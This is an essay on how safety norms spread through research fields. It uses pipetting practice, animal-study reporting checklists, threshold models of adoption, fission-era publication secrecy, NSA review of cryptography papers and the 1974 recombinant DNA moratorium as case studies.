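# How safety norms spread through technical research communities

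## How a safety practice becomes normal in a research field

A safety norm is a practice meant to prevent harm that members of a field expect of one another, whether or not a rule requires it. Over the past century, researchers have adopted many such norms, even when this put them at some disadvantage. They contain dangerous experiments, withhold certain results, and warn manufacturers before publishing flaws in their products. Some of these practices became so ordinary that a newcomer would hardly notice them, while others were endorsed but changed very little about how researchers worked.

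Almost no biologist now pipettes by mouth, drawing liquid into a glass tube by sucking on the end. For roughly a century this was the normal way to measure a small volume, although researchers learned early that it was dangerous. *Hazards of Mouth Pipetting* (Phillips and Bailey, 1966) dates the first recorded infection to 1893, when a physician sucked a typhoid culture into his mouth. In 1915 a reviewer of 57 laboratory accidents blamed mouth pipetting for more than 40 percent of the resulting infections and recommended using a rubber bulb instead. Fifty years later, Phillips and Bailey still found the technique accepted in many laboratories. The British Society for Haematology's *Blood sucking the perils of the laboratory* says it stayed common until the 1970s, and Chemistry World's *Dropping drudgery gets a thumbs-up* now calls it taboo. These accounts agree, but they are descriptions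 by people who know laboratories rather than counts of how many used the technique.

The ARRIVE guidelines, which a British-led expert group published in 2010, list what a paper should report about an animal experiment, such as whether the animals were assigned to groups at random, so that readers can judge how far to trust the result. Many journals endorse the guidelines, but in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) found that none of the 672 animal papers they examined, all accepted by the journal PLOS ONE, followed them in full. ARRIVE is a safety norm only in a loose sense, because it guards against unreliable findings more than against accidents. But following it, like following other safety norms, means doing extra work now, mostly for other people's benefit.

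Norms differ from habits because they depend on what people expect of one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people prefer to follow a norm provided they believe that others follow it and that others think they should follow it too. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is a habit rather than a norm, since people would do it whatever others did.

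A law binds everyone within its scope, and officials enforce it whether or not anyone in the laboratory cares. A technical standard sets a requirement for a thing, such as how accurately a pipette must dispense, and a laboratory can meet it without having any view about how other laboratories behave. A person can hold a scruple alone. A technician who used a rubber bulb in 1920, while everyone else at the bench pipetted by mouth, was following a personal scruple rather than a norm. A practice can fall into more than one of these categories. Iowa State University prohibits mouth pipetting in its written safety rules, and a student who tried it there would presumably also alarm other people in the laboratory.

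### Six channels

A safety practice reaches researchers through papers, journals and conferences, funders, law, professional bodies, or customers. These channels differ mainly in whether they have a gatekeeper, a person or body that can refuse researchers something they need, such as publication, money or a sale.

A paper can explain why and how to adopt a practice, but publishing it gives a researcher no power to reject work that ignores the advice. The paper therefore doesn't change what people do if they never read it, or if they agree with it but are busy. *The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric* (2020) allows a rough comparison between publishing advice and editorial pressure, because it scores journals on how many criteria of rigorous method their articles address. PNAS had published several reports urging more rigour, and its average score rose from 3.33 in 2015 to 3.42 in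 2019. Nature, whose editors pressed authors directly in 2013 and 2014, gained nearly two points over a few years. The periods differ, and so do the authors who submit to each journal, but the gap is large.

Journal editors can refuse to publish a paper, and conference organisers can refuse it a place on the programme. These refusals matter a great deal to an academic who needs a career, but not much to a company or military laboratory that does not publish. An author rejected by one editor can also try another, and editors see a manuscript only after the experiment has been done.

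Funders can act before the work starts, so they are better placed to prevent an accident. After the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA, the US National Institutes of Health made the scientists' recommendations conditions of funding, as Jia Yuan Loke notes in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*. But privately funded laboratories can ignore such conditions.

Legislators can set the heaviest penalties, such as fines, closure and prison, but only within their own borders. They must also define the forbidden act in advance and pay someone to look for it. By the mid-1960s several European countries had outlawed mouth pipetting of dangerous substances, and one denied compensation for lost work to anyone infected that way. Phillips and Bailey still thought regulation would be inadequate unless every worker who handled such substances understood and accepted the precautions.

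A professional body can expel a member or withhold a certificate. That is serious for a surgeon who needs a licence, but most researchers don't need one, and the body can't discipline people who never joined. Customers can also apply pressure by taking their money elsewhere. Loke describes how large pharmaceutical companies pressed the makers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders and buyers, in a market where four manufacturers held 80 percent of sales. Such pressure doesn't work on a university group that sells nothing, or on a supplier with less demanding customers.

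Several channels may bear on the same people, as when journals and law both required researchers to register clinical trials.

### When complying pays

The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), began from the observation that societies do not take obedience to law for granted and spend resources to secure it. His approach treats offenders as people who weigh gains against expected losses. Applied to research, it gives a simple rule. A researcher complies when

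c < p·s + b

where c is the cost of complying, p the chance of being caught if one does not, s the penalty, and b the benefit of complying, including the good opinion of colleagues.

Suppose a safety checklist takes a laboratory 20 hours per paper. Editors check one paper in twenty, and a laboratory caught skipping the checklist loses 100 hours to revision and delay. Doing the checklist properly also saves 3 hours of correspondence with reviewers. On average, then, doing it saves 0.05 × 100 + 3 = 8 hours, less than the 20 it takes, so the laboratory skips it. Doubling the penalty raises the saving only to 13 hours. Checking one paper in five at the original penalty raises it to 23, and the laboratory complies. It would also comply at the original penalty and rate of checking if the checklist took only 7 hours.

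Making the safe practice easy and attractive probably did much to end mouth pipetting. In 1957 Heinrich Schnitger, a German postdoctoral researcher who detested the technique, built a spring-loaded pipette in two days. Asimov Press' *Making the Micropipette* (2024) traces later designs through the adjustable models of the 1970s, which measured small volumes far more accurately than mouth pipetting did. Users who wanted only accuracy got safety too. Laboratories were also banning mouth pipetting in these decades, so the timing alone doesn't show how much each change contributed. But mouth pipetting has survived where the safer tools are less practical, as this explanation would predict. *An Open-Hardware Insemination Device for Small-Bodied Live-Bearing Fishes* (2022) describes researchers who inseminate small fish by mouth pipette because they need both hands for the animal and because micropipettes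 often kill more of the fish.

The rule doesn't account for the fact that researchers misjudge p and that few of them do the calculation. More seriously, it leaves out how b depends on what other laboratories do. A laboratory that adopts a burdensome precaution alone may fall behind its rivals and look fussy, but once most of the field has adopted the precaution, a laboratory without it looks careless.

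### A hundred laboratories

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled choices that depend on how many other people make them. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before the benefits of joining outweigh the drawbacks for that person. Granovetter's main example was a riot, but he meant the model to cover any yes-or-no choice of this kind, including whether to adopt an innovation.

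In a hypothetical field of 100 laboratories, each adopts a precaution once a certain number of others have. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one laboratory at each. The laboratory with a threshold of 0 adopts first, which satisfies the laboratory with a threshold of 1. Two have now adopted, which satisfies the laboratory with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 have adopted. If the laboratory with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first laboratory would adopt, because every other laboratory would be waiting for at least two adopters.

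In Granovetter's notation, r(t) is the share that has joined by time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. Everyone whose threshold has been met joins in the next period, so r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], and the process stops where F(r) = r. That happens at 100 laboratories in the original field but at only one in the altered field, although the average threshold has moved only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter warned against inferring what a group's members want from what the group does, which an observer would probably do here by calling the first field responsible and the second negligent.

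The model may also explain why gatekeepers matter so much. If all 100 laboratories depend on one funder, and it checks whether they comply, it can make adoption worthwhile for each of them whatever the others do. In the altered field, a much weaker gatekeeper would be enough. If it compelled any one of the 99 holdouts to adopt, even the most reluctant, there would be two adopters. That would satisfy both laboratories with a threshold of 2, bringing the total to four, and the rest would follow. If the gatekeeper later dropped the requirement, no laboratory would have a reason to abandon the practice. With a wider gap in thresholds, the gatekeeper would have to compel more laboratories. If every laboratory from 1 to 19 had held out for 20 adopters, it would have had to compel 19 laboratories instead of one.

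Adoption is probably less fragile than the example suggests. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) point out that Granovetter's article contained no empirical test. When they gave each simulated member a small chance of joining early or dropping out, most of the unpredictability disappeared, because a stray early adopter can fill a gap between members' thresholds. They still kept his central point that adoption can stall far below the level members would welcome.

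### Loke's five conditions

Thresholds explain how a practice spreads once someone has adopted it. As a summer fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk, Loke studied the earlier question of when fields start to govern themselves. Self-governance here means that private actors coordinate on problems not obviously tied to profit, with little involvement from government or standards bodies. Loke gathered 20 possible cases, spent an hour or two on each, scored them on how closely they resembled AI development, and kept six.

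Five conditions seemed to make a field's efforts to adopt safety practices more likely. The first was a salient risk. Physicists began withholding fission results as war with Germany approached, whereas nanotechnology researchers had no comparable alarm and their effort failed. The second was an expectation that government would impose rules if the field made none. The others were a small field, support from gatekeepers such as journals or large customers, and support from eminent scientists. Scientists did not have to be unanimous, since James Watson opposed the Asilomar recommendations and they were adopted anyway.

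Most of these fit the decision rule. A vivid danger raises b, gatekeepers raise p and s, and a famous early adopter helps meet other people's thresholds. The threat of regulation fits less well, because regulation would fall on careful and careless laboratories alike, so each has a reason to let the others do the work of preventing it. This problem is easier to overcome in a small field, where members can watch one another, or through an association that acts for everyone. Jennifer Nash found that American trade associations imposed environmental codes on their members in industries that the public and government distrusted. Her main example is the chemical industry's code, Responsible Care.

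Loke's five conditions are best read as hypotheses, because the six cases are weak evidence, as Loke acknowledges. The scores were "uncertain and highly subjective", most of the cases came from biotechnology, and Loke, who is "not a historian", was wary of inferring causes from a sequence of events. No single condition was decisive, and the threat of regulation seems to have been absent in the fission case. Beyond these caveats, six cases are few for separating the effects of five conditions, and in every case somebody tried to address the danger. The sample has no fields where the danger was plain and nobody acted, which would be the natural comparison.

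### Telling whether a channel moved practice

A practice may spread after a new rule without the rule having caused it. To judge the rule's effect, researchers need at least a count of how many people followed the practice before and after. It is better to have a comparison group as well, because it gives some idea of what would have happened without the rule.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox studied Responsible Care, a chemical industry code with no penalties behind it. Its members improved their pollution control, so a before-and-after comparison would have made the programme look like a success. But they improved significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the research covered 1,500 chemical companies and adjusted for plant size and type of product (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). The members'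 improvement is therefore not evidence that membership helped, though the study doesn't prove that membership slowed them down, since firms with worse problems may have been keener to join.

In May 2013 the Nature journals began requiring life-science authors to complete a checklist during revision. For *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019), a team at the University of Edinburgh counted animal papers that reported on all four items it considered most important: randomisation, blinding, sample size and excluded animals. The count rose from none of 203 papers before the change to 31 of 181, or about 17 percent, after it. Among matched papers in other journals, it was 1 of 164 before and 1 of 189 after. This comparison strengthens the case that the checklist caused the increase, though an observational study cannot rule out other editorial efforts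 at the Nature journals in the same years.

Random assignment deals with that problem, and Hair and colleagues used it at PLOS ONE. For a randomly chosen half of submitted animal manuscripts, staff asked for a completed ARRIVE checklist and told authors that the paper could not advance without one. The journal accepted 332 papers from that group, 301 of which had come with a checklist. Yet the typical paper reported 39.5 percent of the relevant items, against 36.8 percent in the group that received no request. Only one of the 38 items clearly improved, the description of how the animals were housed and fed. The p in the decision rule was close to zero, because nobody had compared the checklists with the manuscripts and a paper went forward even if its authors ignored the request twice.

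The same trial gives three very different measures of success: endorsement was widespread, 91 percent of authors formally complied by returning the form, and behaviour changed only slightly. An adoption rate, the share of those a norm covers who follow it, must be based on what researchers do. Asking them is a poor substitute because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, social psychologists have found only mixed evidence that stated beliefs predict actions. Even a careful count can measure the wrong thing. In the Nature study, authors who wrote that they had not randomised their animals satisfied the randomisation item just as well as those who had randomised them.

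## Withholding results before publication: fission physicists and cryptographers

In prepublication review, researchers show a paper to an outside body before it appears, so that the body can ask them to change or withhold it. In 1940, American physicists accepted this for work on nuclear fission, and they kept to it through the Second World War. Four decades later, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, asked academic cryptographers to do the same. Some sent in papers for a few years, but eventually almost nobody did.

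Unlike most safety practices, withholding results works only if nearly everyone takes part. A laboratory that gives up mouth pipetting protects its own staff whatever other laboratories do, but a physicist who withholds a result protects nobody if a rival publishes it the following week. Even a high adoption rate may therefore achieve very little.

### Szilard's first attempt, 1939

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried since 1933 about nuclear chain reactions, in which each nucleus that breaks up releases particles that break up others. *Scientists with a secret* (1976), a history by Weart based on letters and interviews, describes how Szilard proposed in 1935 that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists found scientific secrecy alien and thought the chain reaction unworkable,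 as it was by the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind.

In January 1939, news reached New York that uranium nuclei split when neutrons strike them. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both had wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, and Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst.

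On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the rival group in Paris. He said that physicists might need to stop publishing and that a cable would follow if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot about fission but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, so in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons, which a chain reaction requires.

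Fermi and Szilard had independently found that uranium releases neutrons when it fissions. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March 1939, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to delay publication.

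Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris on 31 March with a fuller plan. Laboratories would still send papers to journals, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. The plan made it easier to comply, because a submission date would show who had made a discovery first. Two prominent British physicists and a Washington group that had been working on fission promised support. Niels Bohr doubted that secrecy was possible but agreed to try, and Szilard's circle brought in John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*.

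Joliot refused in early April. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he and his colleagues could hardly imagine that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact whose only visible sponsors were two refugees. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected copies to leak to Germany. An erroneous press release had made matters worse by suggesting that Americans had already announced the French result. The Washington group had seen only delayed neutrons, which appear seconds after fission and cannot sustain a chain reaction alone. Weart thinks the French might have found the scheme more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it.

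On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. German scientists wrote to two government ministries about it that month. Columbia had released its own papers by then, since there seemed to be nothing left to keep secret.

### The review committee of 1940

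After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans mostly carried on. In February 1940 Szilard sent Tate a paper on how to build a reactor and asked that the printer hold it until a telegram released it (Szilard 1940). He also persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Szilard recognised that this was a larger sacrifice for someone without a reputation, and suggested to the government's uranium committee that young physicists who withheld papers be paid extra. The committee did nothing about secrecy. At its April meeting an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

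That spring Anderson and Fermi measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them, and they found that carbon absorbs very few. When Szilard proposed keeping the figure secret, Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, the senior physicist who looked after the Columbia group, eventually asked Fermi to withhold the result, and Fermi did.

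Private persuasion still did not reach everyone. In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, published the first step in making plutonium from uranium. They had not connected their work with fission, and physicists as far away as Britain protested. By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, a new member of the National Academy of Sciences, had proposed the better approach of having its research council control publication. The council put him in charge of a subcommittee on uranium.

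*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, describes how the subcommittee worked with journal editors. No law required anyone to take part. Editors sent Breit papers they were unsure about publishing, and he usually circulated them to the members before telling the editors whether to publish. Withheld papers still went to a limited number of physicists who needed them. Breit told editors that he expected to publish these papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

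In an interview (American Institute of Physics, *Gregory Breit*, 1975), Breit recalled that some colleagues were sceptical and that he trusted the people he consulted without official clearance. He left out Szilard because there was some prejudice against him. According to Weart, Breit imposed total censorship on American fission research within a few weeks.

The Smyth Report calls the arrangement "very successful in preventing publication", though the writer of an official account had reason to be generous. Better evidence comes from the journal's archives. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes a list of 18 withheld letters and articles that Tate sent for publication in 1946. They included two papers on the discovery of plutonium, submitted in early 1941. Two of the authors, Glenn Seaborg and McMillan, shared a Nobel Prize in 1951, so they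 still received credit despite the five-year wait. We can't calculate an adoption rate from the 18 papers, because nobody seems to have counted how many papers the norm covered. Most American physicists also went into war work, and the Smyth Report notes that the committee soon received almost nothing to review. After the first year or so, the lack of publications is therefore weak evidence of whether physicists would have gone on complying. In 1946 Congress made information about nuclear weapons secret by law from the moment anyone produced it.

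### Did secrecy mislead the German programme?

Weart suggested that publishing Fermi's carbon measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe tested graphite, a form of carbon, and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons to be useful. German physicists turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. In Weart's account, Fermi's figure could have led them back to graphite if it had been published.

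Bothe is usually said to have mismeasured how far neutrons diffuse through graphite. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor experiments, reports that he found a distance of about 35 centimetres when the correct one was about 50. Absorption varies with the inverse square of this distance, so his low figure roughly doubled the apparent absorption, since (50/35)² ≈ 2.

The distance Bothe measured may have been right for the graphite he had. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, recalculated the experiment with modern data and found that his raw measurement fits graphite containing about seven atoms of boron per million. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, detected that level in the same product a few months later. Boron absorbs neutrons so strongly that even this trace mattered. Bothe wrongly attributed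 most of the absorption to the carbon. In its review of February 1942, the German army acknowledged the boron but rejected graphite anyway because it considered purer material practically impossible to make.

That judgement seems reasonable. American success depended on an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, and on a war priority so high that one manufacturer's whole output went to the project. Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke in January 1940 and was short of coke even for steel. Publishing Fermi's secret figure of about 3 millibarns (a unit for how readily a nucleus captures neutrons) would not have revealed much either, because Werner Heisenberg had already predicted the same value from theory. Park and colleagues think Fermi obtained his value partly through experimental error, and a repeat measurement in 1942 gave 4.9 millibarns.

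Publication would still have given the Germans a second reason to doubt Bothe, a year before the army made its decision. After the war, a manager at Siemens, which made the graphite, claimed that the company could have supplied a small amount of purer material in 1940. Secrecy may therefore have kept Germany from building a graphite reactor, but the case for this is weak. Even if it were true, the credit would belong to Szilard and Pegram, since Fermi agreed to withhold the figure before Breit's committee began work. Other withheld papers may have mattered more. By May 1940, Louis Turner of Princeton had worked out that a reactor could produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium, and Szilard persuaded him to delay publication.

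### The NSA and the academic cryptographers

Until the 1970s, advanced cryptography in the United States was largely a government monopoly. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography. In older systems, two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange coded messages. A public-key system lets strangers communicate securely, because anyone can encrypt a message with a key the recipient has published, but only the recipient has the private key that decrypts it. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT soon devised a practical version, now called RSA. According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), whose history draws on interviews and declassified NSA documents, the three offered to mail out a report on it and received 7,000 requests.

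In July 1977 J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which published Hellman's work and was about to hold a symposium on information theory. Meyer warned that publishing papers on cryptography might violate the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which require a licence to export weapons and related technical data. He gave only a home address, but journalists discovered that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later found that he had written on his own initiative.

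Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer for advice and made a case for open research. He accepted that secrecy about codes had served the Allies well in the Second World War, but argued that businesses now needed to protect information on computers and that weak commercial cryptography was itself a threat to national security. He had also tried not to interfere with the NSA's work, but its staff would not tell him which topics to avoid.

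The lawyer concluded that publication was legal, though he warned that Stanford could not go to jail for Hellman. He also advised against letting the students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig present their own papers, because the university might find it harder to justify paying their legal costs. At the symposium on 10 October 1977, the students stood on stage while Hellman presented their papers, and the government took no action.

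In 1978 the government turned to formal secrecy orders. The Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, to keep an encryption device secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The inventors of a cheap voice scrambler received a similar order. After protests and press coverage, the government withdrew both orders within the year. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*, a 1980 report by the House Committee on Government Operations, shows that the Patent Office had to impose an order whenever a defence agency asked for one, and that no court had ever reviewed whether an order was appropriate. Meanwhile, the arms regulations became a weaker threat in May 1978, when a Justice Department memorandum concluded that using them to stop private scientists from publishing cryptographic ideas was unconstitutional.

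Funding offered another way to restrict publication. The NSA had been reviewing cryptography proposals for the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of basic research. In the summer of 1980 the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, told the NSF that publishing the likely results of proposals by Adleman and Rivest would seriously harm national security, and suggested that the NSA might fund them instead. Adleman feared that the work would end up classified. The NSF kept both projects. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the NSF required Adleman to submit any potentially classifiable results and wait up to sixty days for a decision. MIT objected to the same terms for Rivest and negotiated different wording, which delayed that grant until September 1981. It objected to being obliged to submit results, although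 it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other specialists for comment.

### Voluntary review after 1981

Inman first tried to get a law restricting cryptographic research, but an internal NSA history calls the bill "dead on arrival". At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearance and could not judge for themselves whether secrecy was needed. In 1981 it recommended a trial of voluntary review.

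Under this system, the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would return the manuscripts promptly and explain any requested changes as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and publishers could ignore the result. Davida, the group's only dissenter, argued that basic research was hard to separate from knowledge about actual code systems, and that voluntary review might lead to compulsory review.

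By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and objected to two. Wallerstein records that everyone involved was satisfied with how these two cases ended, but doesn't describe what changed. He also estimates that the field had a few dozen researchers and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. If the 46 papers arrived over one or two years, they could have been a quarter to a half of the field's output, though this is a rough guess. Researchers therefore don't appear to have boycotted the process, although MIT's existing habit may account for some of the papers.

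In the law journal article *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (1984), Pierce judged that the voluntary review system had failed. Pierce reported that many researchers saw it as an infringement of academic freedom, and that the people it was meant for had "all but officially ignored" it. That phrase comes from the journalist James Bamford's 1982 book on the NSA, and Pierce gives no count of submissions to support it. Pierce's case is stronger when the system is judged against the NSA's goal of uniform review, which a voluntary system could not guarantee. The agency feared that a single "blockbuster" paper might slip through. It also disliked that journals and the NSA reviewed papers at the same time, since a sensitive manuscript could already be circulating among referees. Covering half of all papers would have been a respectable start for most safety norms,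 but it offered little protection against the release of a single highly sensitive paper.

Accounts of what happened next differ. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that researchers used the process for about a decade before it "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes it as still in effect, with few requests for changes and apparently no lasting harm to research. Banisar's *Stopping Science* (1999) reports that by then almost no cryptographers submitted papers unless they had ties to the NSA. Banisar, a privacy campaigner, was hardly neutral, but the three accounts are compatible if the procedure formally remained in effect after most people had stopped using it. The idea of prepublication review persisted, and in 2011 a US advisory board asked journals to cut details from two papers on bird flu.

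### Openness as a safety norm

Cryptographers had their own reason to think secrecy was dangerous. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtained a full description of it, so that only the key needed to be secret. This is now known as Kerckhoffs's principle. Users can replace a stolen key in minutes, but if the design is compromised, they have to replace every device that uses it. An enemy will probably learn the design eventually, by capturing a machine or bribing an engineer. Publishing it first lets friendly experts look for weaknesses before anyone depends on it.

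The US government issued the Data Encryption Standard in 1977, and banks adopted it widely. Its design was published, but outsiders could evaluate only part of it. An attacker can always try every possible key, and each bit removed from the key halves the work. The NSA pressed IBM, which had designed the system, to cut the key from 64 bits to 48. They settled on 56, which made such a search 256 times easier than with 64. Diffie and Hellman could see that the key was short and campaigned publicly but unsuccessfully against it. The reasons for other changes to the design stayed secret, and critics suspected the NSA of planting a weakness. It later emerged that some of those changes had strengthened the system against a form of attack that few people outside the agency knew about.

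Kerckhoffs's principle did not answer all of the NSA's concerns. It explains why a published cipher can be safe for the people using it. The agency was also worried that foreign governments would adopt such ciphers, or learn from academic papers that their existing ones were weak. On those points a better public design made the problem worse. The two sides were trying to protect different people, so more evidence about the quality of open designs could not have settled the dispute. Within the field, though, publishing became what careful people did, and a designer who kept an algorithm secret invited suspicion. (For flaws in products already in use, researchers later accepted short delays so that the maker could prepare a fix.)

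The government had more success with export licences. In 1996 most encryption software with keys longer than 40 bits still counted as a munition. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit one. Banisar argues that the NSA's controls, including its influence over standards and funding, delayed the widespread use of encryption by more than twenty years. In 1995 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued the State Department for requiring him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code was protected speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, much as the Justice Department had concluded in 1978. An appeals panel agreed in 1999. The appeals court then decided to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, and the question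 never reached the Supreme Court.

### Why physicists complied and cryptographers did not

War is the most obvious difference, and the fission case offers a rough test of whether it mattered. The pact collapsed in April 1939 and held in June 1940, though the field, the danger and many of the people were the same. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier but now felt that the country was essentially on a war footing. German troops were then defeating France. But British and French physicists had also stopped publishing, so an American who kept quiet no longer risked being scooped by physicists in Paris. In terms of Granovetter's model, many of the thresholds that had blocked the first attempt had already been met.

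Breit also had the help of editors, who sent him papers, so an author could not easily avoid review just by failing to request it. The Study Group let authors decide whether to seek review, and they could publish as soon as a journal accepted their work. Cryptographers had other outlets too. Hellman thought that if the government blocked their papers, they would give a hundred talks before submitting them.

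Size doesn't explain much here, although Loke thought small fields could govern themselves more easily. A few dozen cryptographers should have found it easy enough to coordinate in 1981. Growth probably contributed to the later decline, as Inman believed, because it brought in people with no connection to the original bargain.

Trust in the reviewer probably mattered more. Breit's subcommittee was mostly physicists and chemists whom the authors knew, and who could explain in private why a result was dangerous. The NSA often could not give its reasons, and it had an interest in keeping outsiders' codes weak enough to break. Cryptographers also still remembered the Meyer letter and the secrecy orders. The NSA's invitation to cooperate voluntarily was less convincing because the agency had just tried compulsion and, according to Pierce, threatened to use it again when researchers stayed away.

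Commercial demand worked against secrecy in both cases. Joliot published in 1939 partly because he hoped for nuclear power, but in 1940 there was still no fission industry to resist the committee. Cryptographers had potential customers from the beginning. American banks were moving about $400 billion a day by computer in the early 1980s and could not protect those transfers with methods that only the government was allowed to know.

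Physicists who disliked secrecy could still accept that it might keep a bomb from Hitler. Many cryptographers thought that withholding their work would make the public less safe, and Inman eventually came to share much of this view. Foreign governments adopted the new methods more slowly than he had feared, while thieves stole valuable secrets from poorly protected American companies. When Corrigan-Gibbs asked Inman whether he would make the same decisions again, he said he would have been more interested in how quickly the academics could make their systems available.

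## Recombinant DNA: from the Asilomar meeting to conditions on grants

In July 1974 eleven American scientists asked colleagues worldwide to stop doing certain genetic experiments until someone had worked out how dangerous they were. Time's *Doomsday* observed that scientists had not tried to police themselves like this since the physicists of 1939. Szilard's first pact collapsed within weeks, but the biologists' moratorium apparently held everywhere. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed rules for the research and made following them a condition of its grants. Those rules, much amended, still applied in late 2026, when NIH was proposing to replace them.

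Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined from different sources, often different species. By the early 1970s, they could cut DNA at specific points with enzymes that leave "sticky" ends, then join those ends to another piece. A common method was to insert a gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own, and put the plasmid into the bacterium *E. coli*. The bacteria copy the gene as they multiply, so a few copies soon become billions. Biologists call this cloning a gene.

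Scientists worried that the bacteria might carry the gene out of the laboratory. *E. coli* commonly lives in the human intestine and swaps DNA with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. If a technician swallowed a strain carrying genes from a tumour virus, the bacteria might settle in the gut, spread to other people and cause cancer. Bacteria with an added gene for antibiotic resistance might cause infections that doctors could not treat. Nobody had seen any of this happen, but many of the researchers taking up the technique were biochemists. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, they tended to regard viruses as chemical reagents and were not used to microbiologists' precautions.

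### The moratorium of 1974

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was the first person to give up an experiment over safety concerns. His student Janet Mertz planned to splice DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals, into *E. coli*. When she described the plan at a summer course in 1971, Robert Pollack, one of the instructors, telephoned Berg to object. Berg was annoyed, but after talking to colleagues he could not be certain his staff would be safe, so he dropped the experiment.

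Two years later the question extended beyond one laboratory. At a conference on nucleic acids in June 1973, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), described a method that made it much easier to combine DNA from any two organisms. The participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, and the meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, drafted a letter asking for a committee to work out safety guidelines. *Science* published the letter that September, and the Academy asked Berg to lead the committee.

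The committee's own letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974. It asked scientists to put off two types of experiment. One was giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already carry. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signers asked researchers only to weigh carefully any plan to clone ordinary animal genes. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that worthwhile research would suffer. Some of that research was their own, since Boyer and another signer, Stanley Cohen, had pioneered the cloning of resistance genes.

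*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for an AI safety institute, concludes that scientists universally observed the moratorium, although some disagreed with it and nothing enforced it. *Do Research Moratoria Work?* (Cook-Deegan), a paper for a federal bioethics commission, likewise reports no known violations. The evidence is only an absence of reports, but it is fairly persuasive because anyone who did a forbidden experiment in secret would have had trouble publishing it, and rivals were watching closely.

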